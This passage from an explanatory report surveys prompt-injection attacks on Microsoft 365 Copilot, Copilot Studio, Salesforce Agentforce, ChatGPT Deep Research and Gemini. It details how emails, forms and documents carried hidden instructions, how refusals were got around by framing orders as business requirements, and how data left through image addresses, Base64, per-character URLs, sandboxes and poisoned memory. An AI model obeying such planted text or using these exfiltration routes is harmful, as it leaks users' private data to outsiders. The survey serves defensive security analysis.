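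GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a database copy of the public vulnerability record, lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores are based on an attack that works over a network, has low complexity, and needs neither an account nor any action by the user.

The scores differ in how they rate the damage. Microsoft judged that the flaw could affect resources beyond the component that contained it, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that it caused a small loss of integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data. The US database recorded neither. Both scores include 3.9 points for ease of exploitation, but Microsoft's includes 4.7 for impact and the database's includes 3.6. Without a change of scope, CVSS adds the two parts, so the database's score is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. With a change of scope, CVSS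 also multiplies the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's score is 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7), or about 9.3.

Microsoft rated its own flaw as more severe than the independent database did. Its view of the scope seems more natural, because a weakness in the assistant exposed mail and files that other systems were protecting. Aim went further, describing a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. Neither score supports that description, and Aim demonstrated that data could be stolen, not that it could be altered.

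Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected customers, and Ravia wrote that Aim knew of no victims. As of 14 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation, though it judged that the attack could be automated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore classes EchoLeak as a flaw observed in a real product, separate from confirmed attacks in the wild.

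Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that carried the data out, so it was better placed than most vendors to look for victims. It did not explain in its statement how it had checked. Employees could hardly have helped find them, because they would have seen at most a broken image and an answer that did not mention the email.

### Was it zero-click?

EchoLeak took effect only when the victim asked Copilot about something the email referred to, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The victim did not need to open the email. An employee who never used Copilot, or never asked about a matching subject while the email was in the mailbox, would not have lost any data.

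Gruss made a stronger claim to Goldman, that Copilot scans a user's mail in the background, reads the message and follows its instructions. Ravia's technical report does not support this. Gruss may have been referring to indexing, in which software prepares new mail for later searches. Indexing makes an email available to Copilot, but the model can't follow instructions in the email until it receives the text.

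The final version of EchoLeak was zero-click as the term is usually used in this field, where asking the assistant a question counts as ordinary use. Aim's earlier versions were not, since the first required a click on a link and the next required the victim to accept a SharePoint invitation. Gruss also compared the attack to zero-click attacks on mobile phones, which overstates what EchoLeak could do. The most feared of those can take over a phone when a message arrives, whereas EchoLeak's sender had to wait for a suitable question and received only what that question had brought into the assistant's context.

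### Was it the first?

Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first known zero-click AI vulnerability is wrong when stated that broadly, because Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat had used an image that loaded automatically two years earlier. The malicious text in that attack could be in a comment or advertisement on a page the user was reading. Willison (2023) also described Roman Samoilenko's use of image addresses to take data from ChatGPT in April 2023, but that attack required the user to paste in text copied from a hostile site.

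Aim also made a narrower claim, that in previous attacks either the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or the attacker could take only a very restricted range of data. This does separate EchoLeak from the Bing case, in which the user had to open the page and the leak covered only that page and the conversation.

Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot is more similar to EchoLeak. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack, which he demonstrated to Microsoft in February 2024 and made public that August. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious email or shared document, hidden instructions in it made Copilot search for other emails, including ones containing sales figures or Slack login codes. In this respect the attack was more powerful than EchoLeak as Ravia describes it, because it could fetch data that the user's question had not brought up.

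Copilot then wrote the stolen text into a link using invisible Unicode characters that correspond to ordinary letters. The user saw a harmless-looking address, and clicking it sent the hidden text to Rehberger's server. He had reported the invisible characters on their own in January 2024, and Microsoft closed the case the next day as low severity. After he demonstrated the whole chain, Microsoft opened an internal case.

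By July 2024 the attack no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Rehberger asked Microsoft to explain the fix so that other companies could learn from it, but received no answer. The link filter that Aim got around in 2025 may have been part of that fix.

Unlike Rehberger's attack, EchoLeak needed no click. Rehberger had mentioned that retrieval could deliver an injection, but his published steps had the user open the conversation with the malicious document. Zenity Labs presented related work on Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024) states that an outsider could use one email, Teams message or calendar invitation to take over a user's Copilot and make it act on that user's behalf.

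Zenity wrote in its review of EchoLeak that researchers had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months and that the new element was getting past Copilot's image filter. Zenity was defending its own claim to have been first, but the dates support its account. Aim can fairly claim the first published attack chain in which an outsider's email extracted data from a major office assistant without the user clicking anything or pointing the assistant to the email.

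Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak, people had largely considered prompt injection theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either, and Rehberger had extracted sales figures and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot more than a year before Aim's attack became public.

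## Repeated leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot after the fix (2026)

Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak closed the route that Aim Labs had used, but Copilot could still obey instructions in a stranger's email. The same team showed this eighteen months later, on 3 December 2026, when it published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato Networks, a network security company, had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team was now called Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak.

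Other researchers had found more leaks in the meantime. SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis published in June 2026, needed one click. ChatMate, which another firm presented in August, let an attacker hold a conversation with the victim's Copilot.

### A direct order and a "business requirement"

In ReLeak, as in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot followed them when it retrieved the email during an ordinary task for the employee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the instructions could make Copilot look up other information the employee had permission to see. Ravia described EchoLeak's email as able to take only information already in Copilot's context.

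Copilot refused a direct order sent by email but complied when the attacker framed the instruction as a business requirement, Fadilpašić reports in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

The likely reason is that a direct order to send confidential data to an outside address looks like theft, whoever wrote it, which gives both the model's safety training and Microsoft's XPIA classifier something to detect. A business requirement looks like part of the job. As a hypothetical example, suppose an email says that every summary of an order must include a tracking reference. The rule looks harmless, so to reject it, Copilot would have to detect that the writer had no authority to set rules for this company. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the attacks, similarly writes that Copilot could take instructions from untrusted sources as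 part of its work task.

Aim had used much the same trick in 2025, when it addressed its email to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Microsoft had since changed its defences, but the classifier still stopped none of the three attacks.

Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help them find wording that worked. The agents wrote test prompts, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A refusal protects the user on that occasion, but an attacker can also use it to work out which wording to change.

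### An image address that Bing fetched

Cato's first method of extracting data resembled the last step of EchoLeak. Copilot placed confidential information in the address of an image and included the image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically loaded the image through Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose servers passed the information to the attacker's server.

Copilot's content security policy did not prevent this, because the browser contacted only Bing, which the policy permitted. EchoLeak had used a Teams service in the same way.

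### A document that leaked after the chat had ended

The next route used a file instead of an image in the answer. The planted instructions made Copilot create a file containing a link with private data in the address. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where one of Microsoft's background services processed it and visited the link, which leaked the data. Such services often follow links to build previews or check for malware.

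Cato reproduced the attack with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. In its tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file, so closing the chat window would not have stopped the leak. The final request did not involve the employee's browser, so the content security policy did not apply, and a company monitoring its own network would have seen nothing unusual.

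This route probably left more evidence than the others. An image in an answer may disappear with the chat, but a file containing a strange link would have stayed in the employee's storage until someone deleted it, and an investigator who knew what to look for could have found it.

### The code sandbox

Copilot can also write and run Python programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a faulty or hostile program from reaching anything else. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes, but Cato's researchers got around the restriction and used Python code to send confidential data directly to an outside server.

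This was the most direct of the three attacks, because it needed neither a browser nor a Microsoft service to forward the request. Antipov notes that companies can give the same code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those products.

Cato reported all three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026.

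| Route out | Identifier | CVSS score | Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address fetched by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | Not public | 15 November 2026 |
| Link in a generated document | CVE-2026-124132 | Not public | 11 November 2026 |
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

The sandbox flaw first had a score of 7.4. The score may have changed because whoever first scored the flaw assumed that the attack needed the victim's help. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that exposes confidential data beyond the faulty component and has no other effect scores 1.08 × (2.8 + 4.0), rounded up to 7.4, if the victim has to do something. If the victim doesn't, the 2.8 becomes 3.9 and the result rounds up to 8.6. Other combinations of settings could also produce the first score.

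Each of the three routes worked independently, so an attacker who found one blocked could have tried another. Cato did not demonstrate all three in a single attack.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

SearchLeak targeted Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds answers in a company's mail, calendars and files. A link to this search can contain the search text, so the results appear as soon as someone opens the link. The attacker put instructions in place of the search text. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched the victim's mail and placed what it found in the address of an image.

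*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that the data an attacker could steal included email messages, meeting details and one-time login codes. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so a careful employee had little reason to suspect it. Ordinary phishing filters were also unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

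An attacker still had to get past two protections. Copilot was supposed to wrap any HTML, the code used to write web pages, so that the browser would display it as text instead of acting on it. The Russian magazine Хакер explains in *Критический баг в Copilot позволял похищать коды двухфакторной аутентификации* (2026) that Copilot sent the raw HTML to the browser first and wrapped it a moment later, by which time the browser had already requested the image. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two steps finishes first.

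The attack again used Bing to bypass the other protection, the content security policy. The image's address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" function, which the policy permitted, and Bing then requested the image from the attacker's server. The victim saw Copilot return an answer after a few seconds. According to Хакер, none of the three flaws was a serious threat without the other two.

SearchLeak is weaker evidence than ReLeak that Copilot follows instructions in the text it retrieves. Microsoft's software took the attacker's instructions from the link, not from an email or document, and gave them to the model as the user's own search. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's requests from other people's text would have followed them.

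Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores probably differ over whether the attack requires an action by the user. Microsoft's entry, which appears in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), says it does. That gives 2.8 points for ease of exploitation and 3.6 for impact, and the total rounds up to 6.5. If no user action were required, the exploitation figure would rise to 3.9 and the score to 7.5.

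Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, when its public record appeared on 4 June 2026. Less than three months later, Cato had reported a similar route through Bing that, unlike the first, needed no click. The first fix either covered only one of Bing's functions or stopped an earlier step in the attack and left Bing's behaviour unchanged. Either way, Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak without making Bing a safe destination for Copilot's images.

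### ChatMate: a conversation with the victim's Copilot

An attacker who plants an email normally has to decide on all the instructions in advance, as Aim did in 2025. With ChatMate, once one planted document had taken effect, the attacker could send prompts to the victim's Copilot, read the answers and send follow-up prompts.

Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team at the data security company Rubrik, calls this "remote prompt execution" and describes ChatMate as the first publicly documented case. Its researchers Ori Lahav and Dan Avraham presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Forkast reports that they hid the first instruction in a Word document as white text on a white background.

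When the victim gave Copilot the document, the hidden text made Copilot run code in its sandbox. The code escaped through a path traversal flaw, in which a program accepts a file path that leads outside its permitted folder. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that Microsoft had built the sandbox without an internet connection, but the machine underneath it had one. Lahav explained at a press briefing in Tokyo that this made the escape useful. Lahav also said that AI sandboxes are in principle the same as older kinds of containment, and that this one had exposed more to attack than it needed to.

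Rubrik's demonstration lasted about 35 seconds. After the victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document, the attacker gained access to the victim's Copilot from another screen. The attacker asked it to transcribe every document containing a password and to summarise private meetings, and Copilot answered. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the uploaded document.

ChatMate required more action from the victim than ReLeak did. An email can enter Copilot's context without the employee's knowledge, but ChatMate worked only if the employee obtained the attacker's document and chose to give it to Copilot. People routinely do this with reports and contracts from outside, though a cautious employee could have avoided the attack.

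Rubrik reported the flaw, CVE-2026-32193 (severity score 8.8), in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward. Forkast places the patch in Microsoft's June security update, but the April date is probably right because it comes from Rubrik's own briefing. June may be when Microsoft listed the flaw publicly.

### Other leaks, and the consumer Copilot

Johann Rehberger extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, and again with flaws he reported in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he used an HTML preview to send the data out. He also used delayed invocation, planting an instruction that takes effect in a later turn of the conversation, and Copilot's new memory feature, which let an attack persist. Microsoft has patched these flaws too (CVE-2026-24299).

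In May 2026, Microsoft fixed three more flaws that it rated critical, two of them in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Security.NL's *Microsoft dicht kritieke Copilot-lekken die datadiefstal mogelijk maken*, Microsoft revealed only that the software mishandled "special elements" in its input and that an attacker could steal information. That description could fit a prompt injection or an ordinary programming error, so these flaws should not count as repeats of EchoLeak.

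Varonis also attacked the free consumer Copilot twice, with Reprompt in January 2026 and CoSnitch in August. Both attacks began when a user clicked a link containing the attacker's prompt. Varonis found the CoSnitch method by asking Copilot why it would not run such a prompt automatically. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that each explanation revealed more about the safeguards, until Copilot explained how to build a working link. Хакер reports that Microsoft learned of the problem in December 2025, took its first measures in February and completed the fix on 18 August. Varonis did not claim that the same link worked against the workplace product.

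### What each patch closed

EchoLeak, ChatMate and ReLeak all depended on Copilot following instructions in an email or document that an outsider had written. Microsoft's known repairs mostly dealt with what happened after Copilot followed them, by blocking a particular kind of link or forwarding service, or closing a particular hole in a sandbox. Microsoft has also worked on its classifier, but in ReLeak, a suitably worded instruction could still get past it more than a year after the EchoLeak fix.

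The attacks used fewer methods of getting data out than the number of CVEs suggests. Three times in eighteen months, researchers put data in an image address and had a Microsoft service forward it: Teams in EchoLeak, and Bing in both SearchLeak and ReLeak. Rubrik and Cato each got data out through the code sandbox within a few months of each other. Among these attacks, only the generated document that leaked by itself had no close predecessor. The leaks therefore recurred partly because Microsoft had fixed individual faults without removing the general type of fault.

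Repeated patching is normal in software security. Browsers have needed thousands of patches, and people still use them safely. If Microsoft could block every route for sending data to outsiders, patches would be enough to prevent theft, even if Copilot still obeyed an outsider's email. The existing patches do help, because someone who copied Aim's published method today would get no data.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave Copilot is difficult because new functions keep adding more. Copilot can now create files and run programs as well as display answers, and Microsoft added these functions because customers want them. Lahav made a similar point in Tokyo, saying that assistants are useful because they have access to private data, read outside material and communicate with other systems, and that the same three features let an attacker steal data. He said all three were still expanding.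 Blocking these routes also does not stop a planted instruction that only makes Copilot give its user a false answer.

### Cato's verdict and Microsoft's response

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It has a commercial reason to think so, since it sells products for protecting AI agents and testing their security. Varonis and Rubrik are also security vendors. But Microsoft's actions support the central facts, since it patched all three flaws and published a record of the one in the sandbox. The records of the other two were still empty when Cato published its report, so outsiders can check little about those flaws.

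Microsoft has responded mainly by fixing the flaws. It made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). It closed the sandbox route four to seven weeks after Cato's report and the other two after roughly twelve to sixteen weeks, which was faster than for EchoLeak, which took about five months. Infosecurity Magazine calls the response prompt.

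Cato's criticism is that an outsider's email can direct the assistant at all, and the evidence supports this. But "too little" is a judgement about quantity, and testing it would require running the same large set of injections against the Copilot of 2025 and the Copilot of late 2026 and comparing how many succeeded. The later version may resist far more of them, though this might not hinder an attacker much if AI agents can write new injections.

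No victims of ReLeak are known. This statement comes from Cato, although the subheading of Faisal's article attributes it to Microsoft. Cato can report only that it has heard of no attacks, while Microsoft is better placed to look for them, as it was with EchoLeak.

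## Agents that work without a user watching: Deep Research, Agentforce and Copilot Studio (2025)

Most of the attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot took effect while an employee was waiting for an answer. By 2025 vendors were also selling agents that work alone for longer. ChatGPT's Deep Research can spend half an hour reading before it reports to its user, and an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can start work whenever an email arrives. Matsuoka points out that a chatbot without tools can normally leak data only in what it writes, but an agent with tools can send the data to an outside destination it chooses.

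In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks on Deep Research, Salesforce's Agentforce and Copilot Studio. The Copilot Studio attack required the least action from its victims, because no employee had to ask the agent anything.

### A customer service agent that answered any email

Copilot Studio lets a company build its own agent from instructions, documents, tools and a trigger, an event that starts the agent. Microsoft had promoted one such agent, which the consultancy McKinsey used for customer service. The agent read incoming emails, filled in missing customer details from databases and forwarded each request to the right employee. Researchers at Zenity attacked a simplified copy they had built, rather than McKinsey's own system.

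The copy responded to email from any address. It could read a file of account owners, fetch records from a Salesforce customer relationship management (CRM) database and send emails.

The attacker first had to learn what the agent could do. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, one email made the agent reply with the names of its tools. The attacker also got it to name its documents. The attacker then emailed to ask for the account owners' file by name, and a few seconds later the agent sent back the contents. Another email told the agent which tool to use on the Salesforce database, and it replied with customer records. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* stresses that no employee did anything between the attacker's message and the agent's reply.

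Zenity described the result as the theft of the company's entire CRM, but it demonstrated less than that. The file had about ten rows, and the reply with the customer records contained dozens, as many as fitted into one email. Zenity estimated that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. An attacker could presumably have sent more emails to get the rest, but a large database might have required many, and someone might have noticed.

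Ana's office assistant had no reason to obey a gardening newsletter, but a customer service agent is supposed to act on strangers' requests, so training it to ignore every instruction in an email would make it useless. The fault in this case was the agent's access, which let any sender obtain every customer's records.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a classifier that now recognised these injections. Zenity considered this insufficient because an attacker could reword the injection. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, which summarises the research he presented at the Black Hat conference that August, Zenity's Michael Bargury lists the flaw as fixed but explains that this means the injection his team used no longer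 works.

Bargury's team also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet (SecurityWeek gives the figure as over 3,000). An attacker could find these agents too, but the count doesn't show how many would have leaked data. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, many of which it considers overhyped, but calls this one sobering for anyone planning to introduce such agents.

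Zenity's doubts about the fix soon proved justified. On 22 January 2026, Microsoft's platform received a new CVE for a leak that an attacker could exploit without an account, listed as CVE-2026-21520 in stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that this time the attacker typed the instructions into a SharePoint form, and the agent again emailed customer data to an address the attacker controlled.

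### ForcedLeak and the five-dollar domain

Salesforce's own agent platform, Agentforce, accepted an attacker's text through a sales enquiry form called Web-to-Lead. The form is for potential customers who visit a company's website or attend trade shows, and Salesforce stores each submission as a "lead". Anyone can submit a lead, and the company's agent may later read it.

Noma Security found the flaw, named it ForcedLeak, and described it in a report that Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*. The form's name and company fields, limited to 40 to 80 characters, were too short for an injection, but its description field accepted 42,000 characters.

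Noma wrote the injection as a list of questions from a customer. One was what colour red and yellow make, which Agentforce had already answered when the researchers tested whether it would respond to questions unrelated to sales. The list also included a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads. The last item was an instruction to finish with a picture whose web address contained those email addresses.

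An employee then asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer its questions and draft a reply. The agent had access to the CRM, so it looked up the addresses and added the picture. Unlike Zenity's agent, it needed an employee's request to start, but the request was ordinary and the employee had no reason to read the 42,000-character description first. Reviewing the draft before sending it would not have stopped the leak, because loading the picture sent the data out.

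In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called this a classic image leak. As in EchoLeak, a content security policy should have stopped it, but Noma found that one domain on Salesforce's list of permitted sites had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5, and the browser then treated Noma's server as a site Salesforce trusted.

A content security policy lists allowed domains by name and does not check who owns them. Salesforce had let the registration of a listed domain lapse without removing it from the list, which is an ordinary maintenance mistake. Noma correctly noted that the leak required a way around the policy, but the expired domain may not have been the only way. The published list also allowed every address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage and log the requests it receives. Noma did not report trying this, but renewing the expired domain alone would probably not have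 made the list safe.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and gave it a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. It took back the expired domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The new rule, Trusted URLs, took effect on 8 September, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. Administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service (TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*). Noma published its findings on 25 September.

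Salesforce made another change in August, also citing the risk of prompt injection. It announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce would ask a person to confirm standard actions such as changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password. This would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because displaying a picture is not one of those actions. It does limit what else a hijacked agent can do, though each confirmation reduces the time the agent saves.

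The sales form remained vulnerable. Security Boulevard reports that text in a public lead form made Agentforce send CRM data by email, a flaw that Salesforce patched by April 2026. In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, which Salesforce had fixed in August. It also used the lead form, and it got past Trusted URLs. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up a site's name before they contact it. The lookup can reach a server belonging to the name's owner, so data placed in the name can leak even if a filter then blocks the connection.

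### ShadowLeak: a research task that leaked personal data

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. The agent reads websites and documents on a topic the user chooses, and users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on an agent that could read the user's mailbox and open web pages.

The attacker's email looked like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring. It contained instructions to find an employee's name and home address in another message and submit them to a "compliance validation system", which was really the attacker's server. An attacker could hide such instructions in tiny or white text. The user later told Deep Research to study the day's emails and read every source that might help with a new employee process. The agent read the planted email and the genuine one from the personnel department, then opened a URL on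 the attacker's server that included the personal data. It did not ask the user first or display anything unusual.

The security firm Radware described the attempts that failed before its attack succeeded. The agent refused when an email told it to send personal data to an outside address, and also when the email claimed that a user had requested the transfer. Even when the agent accepted the task, it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it.

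The researchers then questioned the agent about its tools and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They learned the name of the function that opens a page, told the agent to use it, and told it to retry after any failure, which they blamed on connection problems. Some requests now got through, but without the data. The attack finally worked when they told the agent to convert the data to Base64 "for security". Base64 writes any data in 64 common characters, and it protects nothing because anyone can reverse it. Radware thought the conversion made the request look harmless to a later check, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

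Radware's email mentioned the reader's "assistant tool" and claimed that the tool had full authorization, whereas Aim's email to Copilot had avoided any mention of AI. Evidently an attacker does not always have to hide that the instructions are meant for an AI.

Radware reported a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" of the final version but did not give the number of tests. The user's request that the agent read everything on the subject of the planted email also made the attack more likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes the same email and user request but reports a 50% success rate, also without giving the number of tests.

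An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Either Radware ran few tests, or the two companies tested different things. The second is quite possible, since Radware had several variants of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. OpenAI may also have tested a different version of the model.

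Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware tested only Gmail but expected the same method to work through other connected services, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub.

### What the victim's company could see

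Companies usually look for leaks at places they control, such as employees' computers and browsers and the office network's internet connection. In ShadowLeak the data passed through none of these, because OpenAI's servers fetched the mail from Google and opened the attacker's address. The company could have seen that an employee was using ChatGPT, and Google's logs might have shown ChatGPT reading the mailbox, but the employee had asked it to do that. Only OpenAI and the attacker could have known which address the agent had opened.

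In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so it was subject to Microsoft's content security policy, which could block it. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open, although OpenAI already restricted the images ChatGPT could display.

The other two attacks would have left more evidence for a company to find. The picture in the Agentforce attack loaded in a browser, so the office network could have recorded the request, though the address looked like one of Salesforce's own. Zenity's agent emailed the stolen records, and a company can inspect its outgoing mail. But a customer service agent routinely emails customer details to outside addresses, so to notice the theft, the company would have to check whether each recipient was entitled to the records in the message.

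Radware recommended monitoring what an agent does and comparing it with what the user wanted, and it was recruiting testers for a product of this kind. The recommendation is sensible, but if the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI would have to do the monitoring or give customers a detailed record of the agent's actions.

The provider, too, may miss a leak if it watches only for data leaving its systems. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an attack that the security firm Check Point published in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are sandboxes that cannot contact one another or the internet directly. But containers from different accounts could all reach the same internal store of software packages, and any container could read the notes that another had attached to items there.

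The attacker gave the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check the store. ChatGPT found further instructions there, fetched data from the victim's Gmail and left it in a note. The attacker's ChatGPT session then read the note, while the victim received a normal answer. The data reached the attacker without any request to an outside website, so a check on web addresses would have found nothing. OpenAI has blocked this method.

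### ZombieAgent and OpenAI's fix

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them. On 26 September 2025, less than two months after this fix, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attacker's email supplied a complete web address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. ChatGPT found the private data and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses in turn. To send "ana", it would open the addresses for A, N and A in that order. It altered none of the addresses, so it leaked the data without breaking OpenAI's rule.

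Web requests may arrive out of order, so Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Spelling out a block of b letters and digits takes

26b + 10b = 36b

addresses, not counting those for spaces. A block of 20 characters therefore needs 720, which is a lot of text for an email but easy for a program to produce.

The attack no longer depended on Deep Research. It began when a user asked ChatGPT to do anything that involved reading their Gmail inbox. The requests again came from OpenAI's servers, and Radware (2026) warned that a company's own security controls could not detect them there. Radware claimed a 100% success rate for an improved version, again without reporting the number of attempts. Bugcrowd did reproduce the attack before passing it to OpenAI.

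Radware also made the attack persist across conversations. ChatGPT stores facts about the user in a memory for later conversations. OpenAI had barred it from using this memory in a chat that had already used a connected account, which should have prevented instructions in a planted email from changing the memory. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the account afterwards. Radware put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved two rules. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and carry out its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second was to remember any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker could then change the agent's instructions by sending a new email. In another test, Radware altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

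The same method could spread an attack. ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the malicious email to each address. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant had forwarded such an email itself. ChatGPT supplied only the addresses, but the next recipient would be affected in much the same way.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, more than eleven weeks after the report, and Babo published his findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI's earlier fix had blocked one way of putting data into an address, but it did not prevent data from being conveyed through a choice among fixed addresses. Johann Rehberger had described this trick in 2023, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

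Later in January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter check, which also covers Deep Research. ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, it either warns the user or refuses to open the address and tells the agent to try a different site. Refusal is more useful when an agent works alone, because no user is there to read a warning.

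This check would stop ZombieAgent if its hundreds of addresses were new. Rehberger calls it a significant improvement but points out that the owner of a large blog probably already has 36 public pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. An attacker with 1,296 pages (36 × 36) could speed up the leak by assigning one to each pair of characters, which would halve the number of requests. Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could make the leak harder by preventing an agent from opening the same page twice in one session, though he had not tested whether it already does.

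## The calendar invitation that made Gemini operate household devices (2025)

The attacks on Slack AI, Copilot, Agentforce and ChatGPT stole or altered data. In August 2025 three researchers showed that planted text could also make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home. They staged the demonstration in a flat in Tel Aviv. They sent invitations containing the text through Google Calendar, asked Gemini about the week's events and thanked it for the answer. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out, the shutters over four windows rolling up, and a boiler switching on.

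The three researchers believed that no earlier attack on a generative AI system had caused a change in the physical world, which is called actuation. Brodt and colleagues' collection of 36 studies and incidents, which one of the three helped compile, includes no other case in which an attacker controlled household devices.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair, of Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach, called their study "Invitation Is All You Need". They use the word "promptware" for prompts built to behave like malware. They attacked Gemini on the web, in its mobile app and in Google Assistant, the Android voice assistant, which now runs on Gemini. They had told Google about the attacks in February, and Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that Google had deployed fixes by the time they spoke at the Black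 Hat conference.

### The orchestrator and its agents

In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans each task and calls specialised agents to carry it out. Separate agents handle Google Calendar, Gmail and the devices connected to Google Home, and a utilities agent can open web pages and apps on a phone. When a user asks what is on their calendar this week, the orchestrator starts the calendar agent, which calls a tool to fetch the events and returns a list that the orchestrator can use to answer.

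Google had two rules to stop hostile text in one agent from affecting the others. The first is that only the orchestrator may start an agent, so a calendar agent that has read a malicious invitation can't start the home agent. The second gives each agent a private context and lets it share only its output with the orchestrator. If the calendar agent reads fifty events and reports three, the text of the other forty-seven doesn't reach the orchestrator.

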